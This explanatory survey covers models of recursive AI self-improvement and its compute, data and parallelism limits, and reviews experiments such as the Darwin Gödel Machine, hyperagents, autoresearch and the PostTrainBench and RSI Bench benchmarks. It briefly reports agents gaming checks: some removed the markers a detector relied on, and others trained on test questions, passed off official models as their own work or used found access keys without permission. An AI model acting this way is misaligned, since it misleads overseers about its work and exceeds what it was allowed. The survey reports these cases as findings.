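Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the laboratory as a whole, including its staff, its tests and the process that turns a good idea into a better model. Burtsev's reproduction number works much like the reactor's k, with improvements in place of neutrons:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI research ability would raise later research productivity if the whole gain reached the next system. The share that reaches the next system after testing, training and release is χ (chi), and σ (sigma) is how much harder research becomes with each gain.

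Suppose an improvement could make later research 10% more productive, but the laboratory gets only half of that gain, or 5%, in its next model because many of the AI's ideas fail their tests or nobody has time to add them. If the same improvement makes further progress 4% harder, R is 1.25 and the gains amplify themselves, but if it makes progress 6% harder, R is 0.83 and they fade.

When AI does all the research and every gain gets through, χa equals λ and σ equals β, if progress is measured on a logarithmic scale. R then equals r. Burtsev adds the share of gains that gets through. A dedicated project could cross the threshold without a cleverer model if it became better at testing its AI's ideas and building them into the next system. People could still take part, as long as they did not hold back too many good ideas. A laboratory could also fall back below the threshold if its AI produced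 more ideas than the staff could check.

In this model, adding staff or computing power speeds up a laboratory without changing R. The laboratory makes more discoveries but also uses up the easy ones sooner. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that a laboratory has crossed the threshold. A laboratory that has only just crossed it may also look the same as one that is speeding up for ordinary reasons.

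As in the reactor, the speed of growth also depends on the delay between rounds. If R is 1.25 and an improvement takes six months to produce a better research system, a gain takes at least 19 months to double, no matter how many researchers the laboratory adds.

Burtsev expects σ to rise as good ideas within a given approach to AI run out, so a period of self-amplification can end. In simulations, Burtsev placed human-level AI and superintelligence at arbitrary points on a scale of capability. Without feedback, human-level AI took 24 years and superintelligence another 72. With moderately strong feedback, R rose slightly above 1 and fell back well before AI reached human level. This brief crossing still shortened the time to human-level AI to 13 years and the time from there to superintelligence to 12. With feedback five times as strong, superintelligence followed human-level AI in less than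 six months.

Nobody has measured a, χ or σ at a real laboratory, so Burtsev chose feedback strengths that would produce different outcomes. The simulations are therefore not forecasts. They also assume that the approach to AI stays the same, but a new approach could lower σ again and start another period of amplification. Laboratories that learn from one another can cross the threshold as a group even when none of them would cross it alone.

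### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the 17-month example, each doubling is shorter than the last. Even infinitely many doublings would take less than 19 months, so in the equation software quality becomes infinite before then. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical asymptote, a vertical line it never crosses. Nobody expects software quality to become infinite in reality, but it matters where the model breaks down and what happens instead.

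Ord traces the problem to the assumption that each tiny improvement immediately helps with the next. In practice, a system has to finish a turn of the loop before it can use what it has gained. Suppose a turn takes a month and each turn adds the square of the system's current ability. Starting from 1, its ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 after four months. This is far faster than exponential growth, because the percentage gain increases every month. The ability is still finite, whereas it would become infinite after a single month if the same rule worked continuously.

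A finite number of turns can't add up to infinite ability, however large the gains are. There can be a vertical asymptote only if the system completes infinitely many turns in a finite time. For that to happen, the generation time (the length of a turn) has to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. If the turns take 1 month, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they take two months in total. If they take 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, so there is no vertical asymptote.

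Ord proves that a vertical asymptote occurs if and only if the total length of all the turns is finite and ability grows without limit as the turns continue. Even small, shrinking gains are enough if they add up without limit and the turns shorten quickly enough. If the turns don't shorten quickly enough, even larger gains won't produce an asymptote.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero, since some steps in building a better AI take a minimum amount of time. He finds it plausible that growth would be faster than exponential while AI was shortening the generations, then settle into a very fast exponential once they could get no shorter. Eventually it would level off as improvements ran out. This would still be a takeoff. Ord points out that even if AI only made research ten times faster and held it at that speed, the world would get a decade of progress every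 year.

These papers don't all use r for the same quantity. Ord's r is 1 + λ − β, the whole exponent of A in the equation for full automation, while Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill, and Eth and Davidson use r for λ/β or something equivalent. Both versions equal 1 at the threshold, and both happen to be 1.39 in the 17-month example, but they can differ widely in other cases. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, λ/β is 2 but Ord's r is only 1.25.

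His analysis also implies that measuring returns can't establish whether growth has a vertical asymptote, because that depends partly on returns at levels of A not yet reached. Suppose a laboratory finds over two years that each 1% gain in A makes its research 1.2% faster. If the growth equation holds with fixed exponents, the laboratory is heading for an explosion. But if returns drop at some higher level of A, the acceleration will end. Likewise, a laboratory that measures returns below the threshold can't be sure they will stay there.

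Ord still counts high returns as some evidence for an explosion and low returns as some evidence against one. Close to the threshold, though, small differences in returns lead to very different outcomes, and today's measurements of AI ability are too rough to detect those differences. He therefore suggests also tracking whether returns are rising or falling, and how far and how quickly laboratories can shorten each cycle of self-improvement.

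## Whether compute, data and time hold the loop back

The growth equation includes only research labour and software quality. A laboratory also needs chips for experiments, time for training runs to finish, data to train on, and people for any work that AI can't yet do. If one of these stays scarce while AI labour multiplies, progress may not accelerate even with r well above 1.

### Chips for experiments

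Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips for 50 experiments a week, five of which lead to improvements. AI then adds the work of 10,000 more researchers, but the laboratory gets no more chips. If only a full experiment can show whether an idea works, most of the new researchers will wait for chips. But if they can predict which experiments will fail, or get the same answers from much smaller experiments, the same chips might produce 20 or 30 improvements a week.

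Economists use the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute to measure how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, scarce compute caps research however much labour there is. The table shows how much total research effort grows as labour increases, if labour and compute start with equal weight and compute stays fixed.

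| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out how the threshold depends on the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If the elasticity is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as usual. If it is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight, so it has to exceed 2 in the table's example. If it is below 1, extra AI labour can't keep progress accelerating. An explosion would then require each idea to make the next one easier to find, in which case human researchers could cause one without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

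The elasticity estimate comes from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using much more compute per employee, and these companies did. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, meaning that research compute per employee rose 2.58% for each 1% rise in salaries relative to the price of compute.

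Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

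An invented example shows how the same spending can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries, and a company responds by using 300 times as much per employee. It seems to be readily replacing people with compute. But suppose its largest training run has also grown 500-fold, and its experiments have to grow by the same factor to stay informative. Each experiment then costs 50 times as much relative to salaries, yet the company still runs 60% as many per employee, so it seems unable to do without experiments.

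Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Doing so assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. The first estimate rests on better data, but it drops to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. Also, if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result.

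The two versions differ on whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. A laboratory could test this by trying 100 proposed changes in small training runs of a fixed size, then checking which of them help in each new generation of larger models. The first version is closer to the truth if results from the small runs keep predicting which changes help, and the second is closer if those predictions get worse as the models grow. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but consider the question open. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity more directly.

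In reply to the compute objection, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need, so the same chips could run more and more of them. This argument holds only if experiments can stay small. If each experiment has to use 1% of the compute of the largest training run, and that run still uses as much compute as before, doubling the efficiency of both doesn't change the number of experiments.

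A stronger reply is that AI could get more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (2026) tested this with Anthropic's Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort, and in a fourth setup that made it keep thinking, rather than sit idle, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The more the model thought, the higher it scored on a measure of how efficiently it used compute. This is direct evidence that thinking can replace some compute, though it doesn't show whether the gains would continue with thousands of times more thinking, or in experiments on the largest models.

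### Waiting for training runs

A frontier training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. At that pace, a laboratory that retrains its best model from scratch each time, one run after another, gets at most four generations a year. The research group Epoch AI found that training times had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects the growth to stop at around nine months, which the trend would reach in about 2027.

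The useful length of a training run is limited because a long run keeps using the methods it started with. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) explained in *The longest training run* that a later run can overtake an earlier one by using better chips and algorithms. Runs should therefore get shorter if software progress speeds up. If the chips stay the same and training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the best model for a given date comes from a run of about six and a half months. If efficiency improves ten times as fast, that run lasts about 20 days.

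Eth and Davidson also expect better algorithms to shorten training. But if a laboratory uses an efficiency gain only to finish sooner, the model is no better. Suppose efficiency doubles with each generation and the laboratory splits the gain, so that each run does about 41% more effective training in about 71% of the time. Starting from three months, ten generations would take about ten months instead of 30. However, the tenth run would last only four days, and researchers would have to double efficiency again just as quickly. The runs would also eventually reach the minimum generation time that Ord expects.

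Changing a model's scaffold or training the same model further avoids the wait for a new pretraining run. Chan and colleagues say further training might avoid the need for long runs, but that it is unclear how much it can improve a model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers may also need a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. Tests of AI agents on short engineering tasks mostly leave out this delay.

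### How many researchers can work at once

The growth equation assumes that any number of researchers can work in parallel. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible, partly because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

Suppose an AI project needs ten three-day tests in a row, and each result determines what to test next. The project takes a month. If every test has two possible outcomes, a laboratory with enough chips could run every possible test at the same time and finish in three days, but it would need 1,023 tests instead of ten. With 20 tests in a row, it would need about a million. The laboratory would also have to know every possible test in advance, and researchers often think of the next test only after seeing the last result.

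Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine what they find. Trammell calls the tools for doing this "parallelization technology" and argues that research effort is limited by these tools or the number of researchers, whichever is scarcer. If the tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual threshold applies. If they improve less quickly than that but faster than technology overall, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it keep accelerating.

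In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed hardware, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one. The prediction also requires knowing how quickly the tools improve, which researchers have barely studied.

*AgentRxiv* (2025) gives a small example of duplicated work. One automated laboratory reached 78.2% accuracy on its task after writing 40 papers in sequence, while three laboratories working in parallel and sharing their results reached 79.8% after writing 120. The parallel laboratories reached each level of accuracy sooner, but sometimes ran similar experiments before seeing one another's results. This is only weak evidence of a limit on parallel work, because the last few percentage points may have been harder to gain. Trammell suggests a cleaner test, in which larger and larger groups of agents get the same amount of time to speed up the training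 of a small language model.

AI systems that do research may also be much easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy of a model can start with everything the other copies have learned, and can read their experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore expects automation to cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. He also expects developers to find ways to make copies of the same model differ more in their biases.

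### Data and automatic checks

Developers have relied heavily on internet text and examples written by people. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

For mathematics and coding, developers can replace many human examples with automatic checks. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in every 50 attempts. In 200 attempts it will produce about four correct solutions, and if a program can pick them out, the model can learn from them. If the checker is instead another model that accepts every correct solution and a tenth of the wrong ones, about 20 wrong solutions will get through with the four correct ones, so roughly five-sixths of the new training data will be bad. And if the model never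 solves the problem, it has no correct solution to learn from.

Automatic checks also work for parts of AI research, such as speeding up training code. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) contrasts software, where AI can repeat nearly every stage thousands of times on a computer, with drugs and chips, which need physical tests. This difference is one reason an acceleration could stay limited to fields such as software.

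Decisions such as which question to study remain hard to check, as Salvaggio objected. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, two researchers said that coming up with ideas was relatively easy for AI, but telling good ideas from bad was harder. Data came up as a constraint in five of the interviews, and one participant said it sets "the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you."

A self-improving system might partly make up for a lack of new text by finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has worked like adding data, because it lets models learn more from the same examples. The system would still need some way to find out whether its judgements about research were right.

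### Tasks that only people can do

Suppose a researcher finishes a project every ten days and spends one of those days on decisions that AI can't make. If AI does everything else instantly, the researcher can finish a project every day, which is ten times faster. Better AI can't speed up the research further until it takes over some of the decisions.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies a formula from computer design, known as Amdahl's law, to this kind of problem. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times faster, the total speedup is

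1 / (1 − f + f/S)

If AI takes over 90% of the work and does it 100 times faster, the whole process becomes about 9.2 times faster. Infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 10 times. But if AI at the original 100-fold speed also takes over half of the remaining human work, the speedup rises to almost 17 times.

The formula assumes that nobody can work around the slow tasks, but a laboratory could hire more people for them or choose projects that need fewer human decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) therefore treats the strength of the bottleneck as a separate quantity, alongside the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

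In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which advances in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work elsewhere makes growth infinite within six years. They calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article about the paper, that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. These figures assume that the tasks still left to humans can't hold back everything else.

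When the tasks humans still do can hold back the rest, each additional AI worker adds less, and growth slows. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the speed needed. If AI does its own tasks almost instantly, research effort depends only on the human share of the work. With r at 1.39, as in the earlier 17-month example, that share has to fall by more than 39% each time software quality doubles, for example from 10% to about 6% and then to less than 4%. If it falls more slowly, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though research effort keeps rising.

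The kind of improvement therefore matters. More efficient AI lets a laboratory run more copies, but only on tasks AI could already do. More capable AI can take over new tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two effects separately. One number measures how much each 1% improvement in technology increases AI research work per unit of compute, and the other measures how much it shrinks the human-only share. The rough calculation above requires the second number to be at least 0.72.

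Nobody knows its real value, and Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. The result from Davidson and colleagues also relies on improving hardware and money from a growing economy, so it shows that fast automation can overcome human bottlenecks in principle, but not that a software company with a fixed number of chips could do so.

### Where a small project is at a disadvantage

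Compute is probably the hardest limit for a small dedicated project. Suppose the project has 1,000 chips and a large laboratory has 100,000. If a useful experiment takes 1,000 chips for a week, the laboratory can run 100 at once, while the project can run one and has no chips left to run its AI researchers. If an experiment takes only ten chips, the project can run up to 100 at once. The laboratory could run 10,000, but it might not be able to find that many worth running or combine their results. So the project's chances depend heavily on which version of Whitfill and Wu's model is right.

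A project of that size could not pretrain a frontier model, because a run that takes the laboratory three months would take the project 25 years. It would have to train smaller models or start from someone else's model and improve it through further training and better scaffolds. The gains from those improvements may level off until a better starting model becomes available.

The project can use automatic checks as easily as the laboratory can, but it has fewer records of how experienced researchers choose and abandon ideas. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies have unmatched data on their own work, and a large laboratory could use this data to teach AI the judgements that are hardest to check. The laboratory also has more people to make those judgements in the meantime.

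The project is at less of a disadvantage when research depends on a long series of small tests. Ten three-day tests in a row take a month at either company, and the laboratory's other 99,000 chips can do little to shorten that time.

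## What self-improving systems have achieved so far

Most self-improving systems so far run on small, quick tests, so they avoid some of the limits on compute and time. It is still unclear whether they get better at improving. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that act in virtual worlds and as robots, uses a strict test in which the changed system must be better at making the next improvement than a frozen copy of the old system. Few of the surveyed systems even change the part of themselves that produces improvements.

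### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite would help before making it, which is practically impossible for a program built around a language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead makes the change, then measures the result on coding tasks.

They deliberately started with a simple agent. It used a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round has four steps:

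1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, then 50 more if it does well enough. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

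The program is more likely to pick parents that score well and have few working offspring. For example, it is about as likely to pick an agent that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no offspring as one that solves half and has nine. This lets the search continue from versions that look poor at first. In the main run, scores fell and recovered twice along the line of agents leading to the best one.

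After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, which are real problems from open-source Python projects. The original agent had solved 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system had learned to view part of a file, replace a few lines without rewriting the rest, and try again if its first answer changed only the tests. It had also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

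A human-designed agent using the same model solved 51% of the same SWE-bench tasks. So on that benchmark the system started out weak and caught up with human work, as Christiano would expect. On Polyglot, the system did better than Aider, a popular coding agent that people had been developing for about a year.

The control runs show how much of this came from self-improvement. In one, the original agent made every change, so the improver never got better.

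| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points when the original agent made every change, compared with 30 points in the full system. Almost two-thirds of the full system's gain therefore didn't require an agent that got better at making changes. The other 11 points are evidence that earlier self-edits helped with later ones. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the original agent made the changes.

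This evidence has limits. The full run and the control had the same number of rounds, but the full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the control cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot and got similar scores, but they report only one score for each control.

The system also could not change its model, its tests, the rules for choosing parents, or the instructions that o1 used to suggest improvements. A person had therefore designed the part that decided what to work on.

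In a separate test, the researchers tried to reduce false claims about tools, such as an agent saying it had run tests when it hadn't. The Decoder reports that the system developed ways to flag these claims, but some versions got around the check by removing the markers the detector depended on, without fixing the problem. In the main coding runs, the researchers found no agents with hard-coded answers, although o1 had access to the hidden tests when it made its suggestions. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also doubled the original agent's score on Polyglot, which it had never seen, so most of its improvement was probably real.

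### Swapping the improver

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an article by the company that helped build the system, treats a better coding score as proof of better self-improvement, because editing a coding agent is itself a coding task. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* describes a later system that rates each agent by the scores of its descendants, because the paper found that an agent may score well but produce poor successors. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point.

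A direct way to test whether an improver has become better is to take it from an improved system, put it into a fresh one, and compare it with the original. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hyperagents* with a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parents stay fixed.

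The researchers first ran hyperagents on two kinds of task, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing the reward that teaches a simulated robot to walk. They then moved the resulting agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. For this test they froze the meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to improve the task agent. A score of 1 would mean that every grade matched the human expert's.

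| Parts taken from earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the improved meta agent. It had built a record of which changes had raised or lowered scores, and a memory for its conclusions. Its notes recorded that one version had been too harsh on papers and that a much later one had overcorrected, accepting 94% of them. Improvers from the Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gain on the grading task, even though people had adapted that system to the two earlier kinds of task.

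This is the clearest evidence so far that a system can get better at making improvements and carry that skill over to new work. But part of the gain came from fixing the format of the answers, since the starting agents scored zero because their answers were in the wrong format. The original improver usually failed to fix even the format in 50 rounds.

Longer runs are less encouraging. After 200 rounds of self-editing, hyperagents that started with the improved parts reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The higher score was only 0.01 above what the frozen meta agent had reached in a quarter of the rounds.

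In coding, letting the system edit its improver made no clear difference either. The hyperagents' Polyglot score rose by about 18 points and the Darwin Gödel Machine's by 16.5, both to around 30%. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

### Loops that improve training

A system can also improve the code that trains language models, but the system itself improves only if someone uses the better code to train its next model.

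AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a language model to improve programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores new programs. The language model writes variations, the evaluator runs and ranks them, and the best correct ones go into a pool from which the model's next examples are drawn. The search also keeps some programs that differ in length or complexity, so the pool doesn't fill with near-copies. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection.

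*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix-multiplication kernels among AlphaEvolve's uses. A kernel is a small program that does one kind of calculation on a chip, and training a model involves a huge number of matrix multiplications. Google used some of AlphaEvolve's improvements to train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

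That completes a loop, but probably a weak one. Suppose a better kernel cuts training time by 1%, and Google uses the saving to train the next model 1% longer. For the gain to sustain itself, the new model would have to find another 1% saving that the old model would have missed. Training 1% longer usually improves a model very little, so most of the next saving would have to come from somewhere else. AlphaEvolve's search procedure and evaluators don't improve unless people change them.

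In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried a much simpler loop that he called "autoresearch". A coding agent edited the training code for a small language model, ran a short experiment and kept the change if the model made fewer errors. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they made a larger model train about 11% faster.

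In *Auto-research*, adlrocha explains that one of the improvements fixed a flaw skilled researchers had overlooked for months. Part of the model had no regularisation, a standard way to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. The time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. GPT-2 originally took 168 hours to train, so people had already made most of the progress through better methods and hardware.

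Karpathy's result shows that findings from small experiments can carry over to a model with twice as many layers, though both models were tiny by commercial standards. The coding agent itself did not change, so this isn't recursive self-improvement. If Karpathy ran the agent again on the improved code, it would have fewer easy mistakes to find and would be no better at finding them.

Recursive published results from its own research loop in June 2026. The system combines promising lines of research and checks whether an apparent gain came from luck or from exploiting the test. A summary from the conference organiser AI Engineer gives the scores:

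| Test | Previous best | Recursive's result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat: error of a small language model after a fixed amount of training, in bits per byte | 0.9372 | 0.9109 | 2.8% lower, or the same quality 1.3 times faster |
| NanoGPT Speedrun: time to train a small model to a set quality | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds | 2.8% less time |
| SOL-ExecBench: how close GPU kernels come to the estimated best speed, where 1 is the best | 0.699 | 0.754 | 18% less of the gap left |

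Some of these results were harder to achieve than one would guess from the percentages. People had already set 83 records on the NanoGPT test, and dozens of people working with hundreds of agents had set the earlier NanoChat record. Beating these records is good evidence that the system can do useful research when a computer can score the result quickly.

But all three scores measure the code that the system worked on, not the system itself. Recursive's AI later did much of the work on the company's first model, Flint, so the company is beginning to use its research loop to build models. To show that its gains compound, Recursive would also have to demonstrate that a system using the new model does better research than the June system on the same budget.

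### Automated researchers

Sakana AI's AI Scientist is one of two other projects that have tried to automate more of a researcher's job. It generates ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them, and the team described it in *Nature* on 26 March 2026. Its output is a paper, which doesn't change the AI Scientist unless someone builds the finding into its model or code. Sakana AI plans to have it build better models, which would let its research improve the system itself.

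Some of the company's earlier work comes closer to that plan. In 2024 it used language models to invent DiscoPOP, a method for training language models on people's preferences. In 2025 it used its ShinkaEvolve program to find a better way to spread work among the parts of a model that uses only some of its parts at a time. Both methods could help train a better researcher, but neither result shows that this has happened.

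Anthropic gave its automated researchers a problem called weak-to-strong training, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The score is the fraction of the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's potential that the training closes. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the student could reach 80% with perfect teaching, a student that reaches 70% closes half the gap and scores 0.5.

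Anthropic reports that two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days on the problem. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings on a forum, then reached 0.97 in five more days. The copies did a total of 800 hours of research, at a cost of about $18,000. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours, so the copies spent roughly seven times as many.

Gentic.news reports that the winning method then failed to produce a statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet, one of its commercial models. The copies had used small open models, and their findings may have depended on those models or on that particular test. If the method had worked, Anthropic could have used it to train later versions of Claude. The loop failed at the step from a research result to a better production model, which Burtsev's χ is meant to measure.

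A second experiment in August 2026 had more success with transfer. Anthropic gave Claude ten kinds of bad behaviour to fix in AI models, including deception. Claude's methods worked on tests it hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had used, though the difference in size between a small open model and a leading commercial one is far greater. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 20% for human researchers, but the 28 people in the comparison had at most eight hours each.

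In both experiments, Claude improved other models while its own weights stayed the same. The results show that AI can search for better training methods faster than people in some areas, but not that doing so made Claude a better researcher.

### Benchmarks of the ability

In these projects, the researchers chose their own problems, so their successes may not be typical. Benchmarks give many models the same research tasks. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small raw model, a target test and ten hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The agent has to find its own data and write its own training code.

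The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score to 23.2%. The official versions of the same models, post-trained by their developers, averaged 51.1%. The raw models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% when their instructions included a few worked examples. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from teaching the models what an answer should look like.

Agents did much better with a single, clearly scored skill. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to use software functions, and the resulting model scored 89%, while Google's version scored 67%. Google had been training a general assistant, so the comparison favours the agent. But developers spend thousands of GPU-hours on post-training, and the agent had only ten.

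In one recorded attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to teach a model to write short programs. It lost almost six of them to a training run that used about 200,000 examples and couldn't finish in time. It then cut the data to a tenth, fixed an error in the model's files and trained again. The model's score rose from zero to 37%, with less than an hour left.

Rank and colleagues caught some agents cheating by training on the test questions, submitting an official model as their own work, and using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A judge model looked for violations of the two main rules, and a run that broke them got only the raw model's score. In a self-improvement loop without such a judge, a copied model would look like a large gain.

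Scale's RSI Bench, released on 2 December 2026, covers more of the process. Its 45 tasks come from ten areas of AI research, including training data, model design and building better evaluators. Each task starts with a working method, which an agent has up to 12 hours of H100 time to improve. A hidden test then measures how much of the gap between the starting score and the best possible score the agent has closed. In one task, the starting method solves 11% of problems, so an agent that reaches 74% has closed 63 of the remaining 89 percentage points, or 71% of the gap.

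*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports results for 13 models. GPT-6.2 Astra closed the most of the gap, 29.7% on average, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks, but models made more progress on infrastructure and post-training. Many failures came from poor research habits, such as stopping early, testing the wrong ideas or looking for shortcuts.

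Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet". The pretraining scores support this conclusion for a system that would have to run the whole process by itself. They are weaker evidence about a laboratory, which can leave the hardest decisions to people and still benefit from using AI for the rest. The best possible score is a theoretical limit that may be unreachable, so a score of 29.7% doesn't mean that the model is 29.7% as good as a human researcher. Twelve hours on one chip may also be too little to discover much about pretraining.

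Scores are rising quickly on both benchmarks. On PostTrainBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. On RSI Bench, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by almost five points, though OpenAI released the two only about a month apart. Neither benchmark can measure how much of this progress came from AI's own research. Both also test only one round of improvement, so the improved model never becomes the researcher.

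### How far a loop around a fixed model can go

A better scaffold can greatly improve a model's performance. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's own scaffold but only 7.7% with an open-source one. This gap is larger than the one between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A self-improving system that starts with a poor scaffold can therefore improve a lot before it needs a better model.

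The improved scaffold from the Darwin Gödel Machine also helped a later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks with it, compared with 19% with the original scaffold. A project could therefore keep most of what it has learned by reusing its scaffold when a better model comes out.

Improvements to a scaffold don't always transfer to other models. The Polyglot run improved a scaffold for OpenAI's o3-mini. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved scaffold scored only a little over one point higher than the original. Some of the changes probably made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that the Claude models didn't have.

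According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, such a loop of self-revision levels off if the set of changes the agent can reach stays the same, and it can keep accelerating only if that set keeps growing. A new tool can enlarge the set even when the model is frozen. For example, an agent that builds a program for running experiments in parallel may be able to test ideas that were too slow to try before. An agent that only rewords its instructions will soon run out of useful changes to try.

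Coding agents level off in practice, but so did human programmers before they had AI tools, so the levelling off doesn't prove that a frozen model was the cause. The remaining tasks may be harder, or the tests may have little room left for improvement.

These explanations are hard to separate in the hyperagent results. All the longer runs that began with a simple task agent ended near 0.6 on mathematics grading. When the system started with a grader designed by people, its score rose from 0.67 to 0.70, so the simpler runs had not reached the limit of what the model could do. On the full set of problems, the grader's accuracy rose from 56% to 60%.

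In these systems, gains have compounded most clearly when the improver was poor at first and had an obvious way to get better, such as keeping notes. When a fixed agent improved someone else's training code, the gains added up but did not compound. Nobody has yet published a series of improvers in which each builds the next and each is easier to build than the one before.

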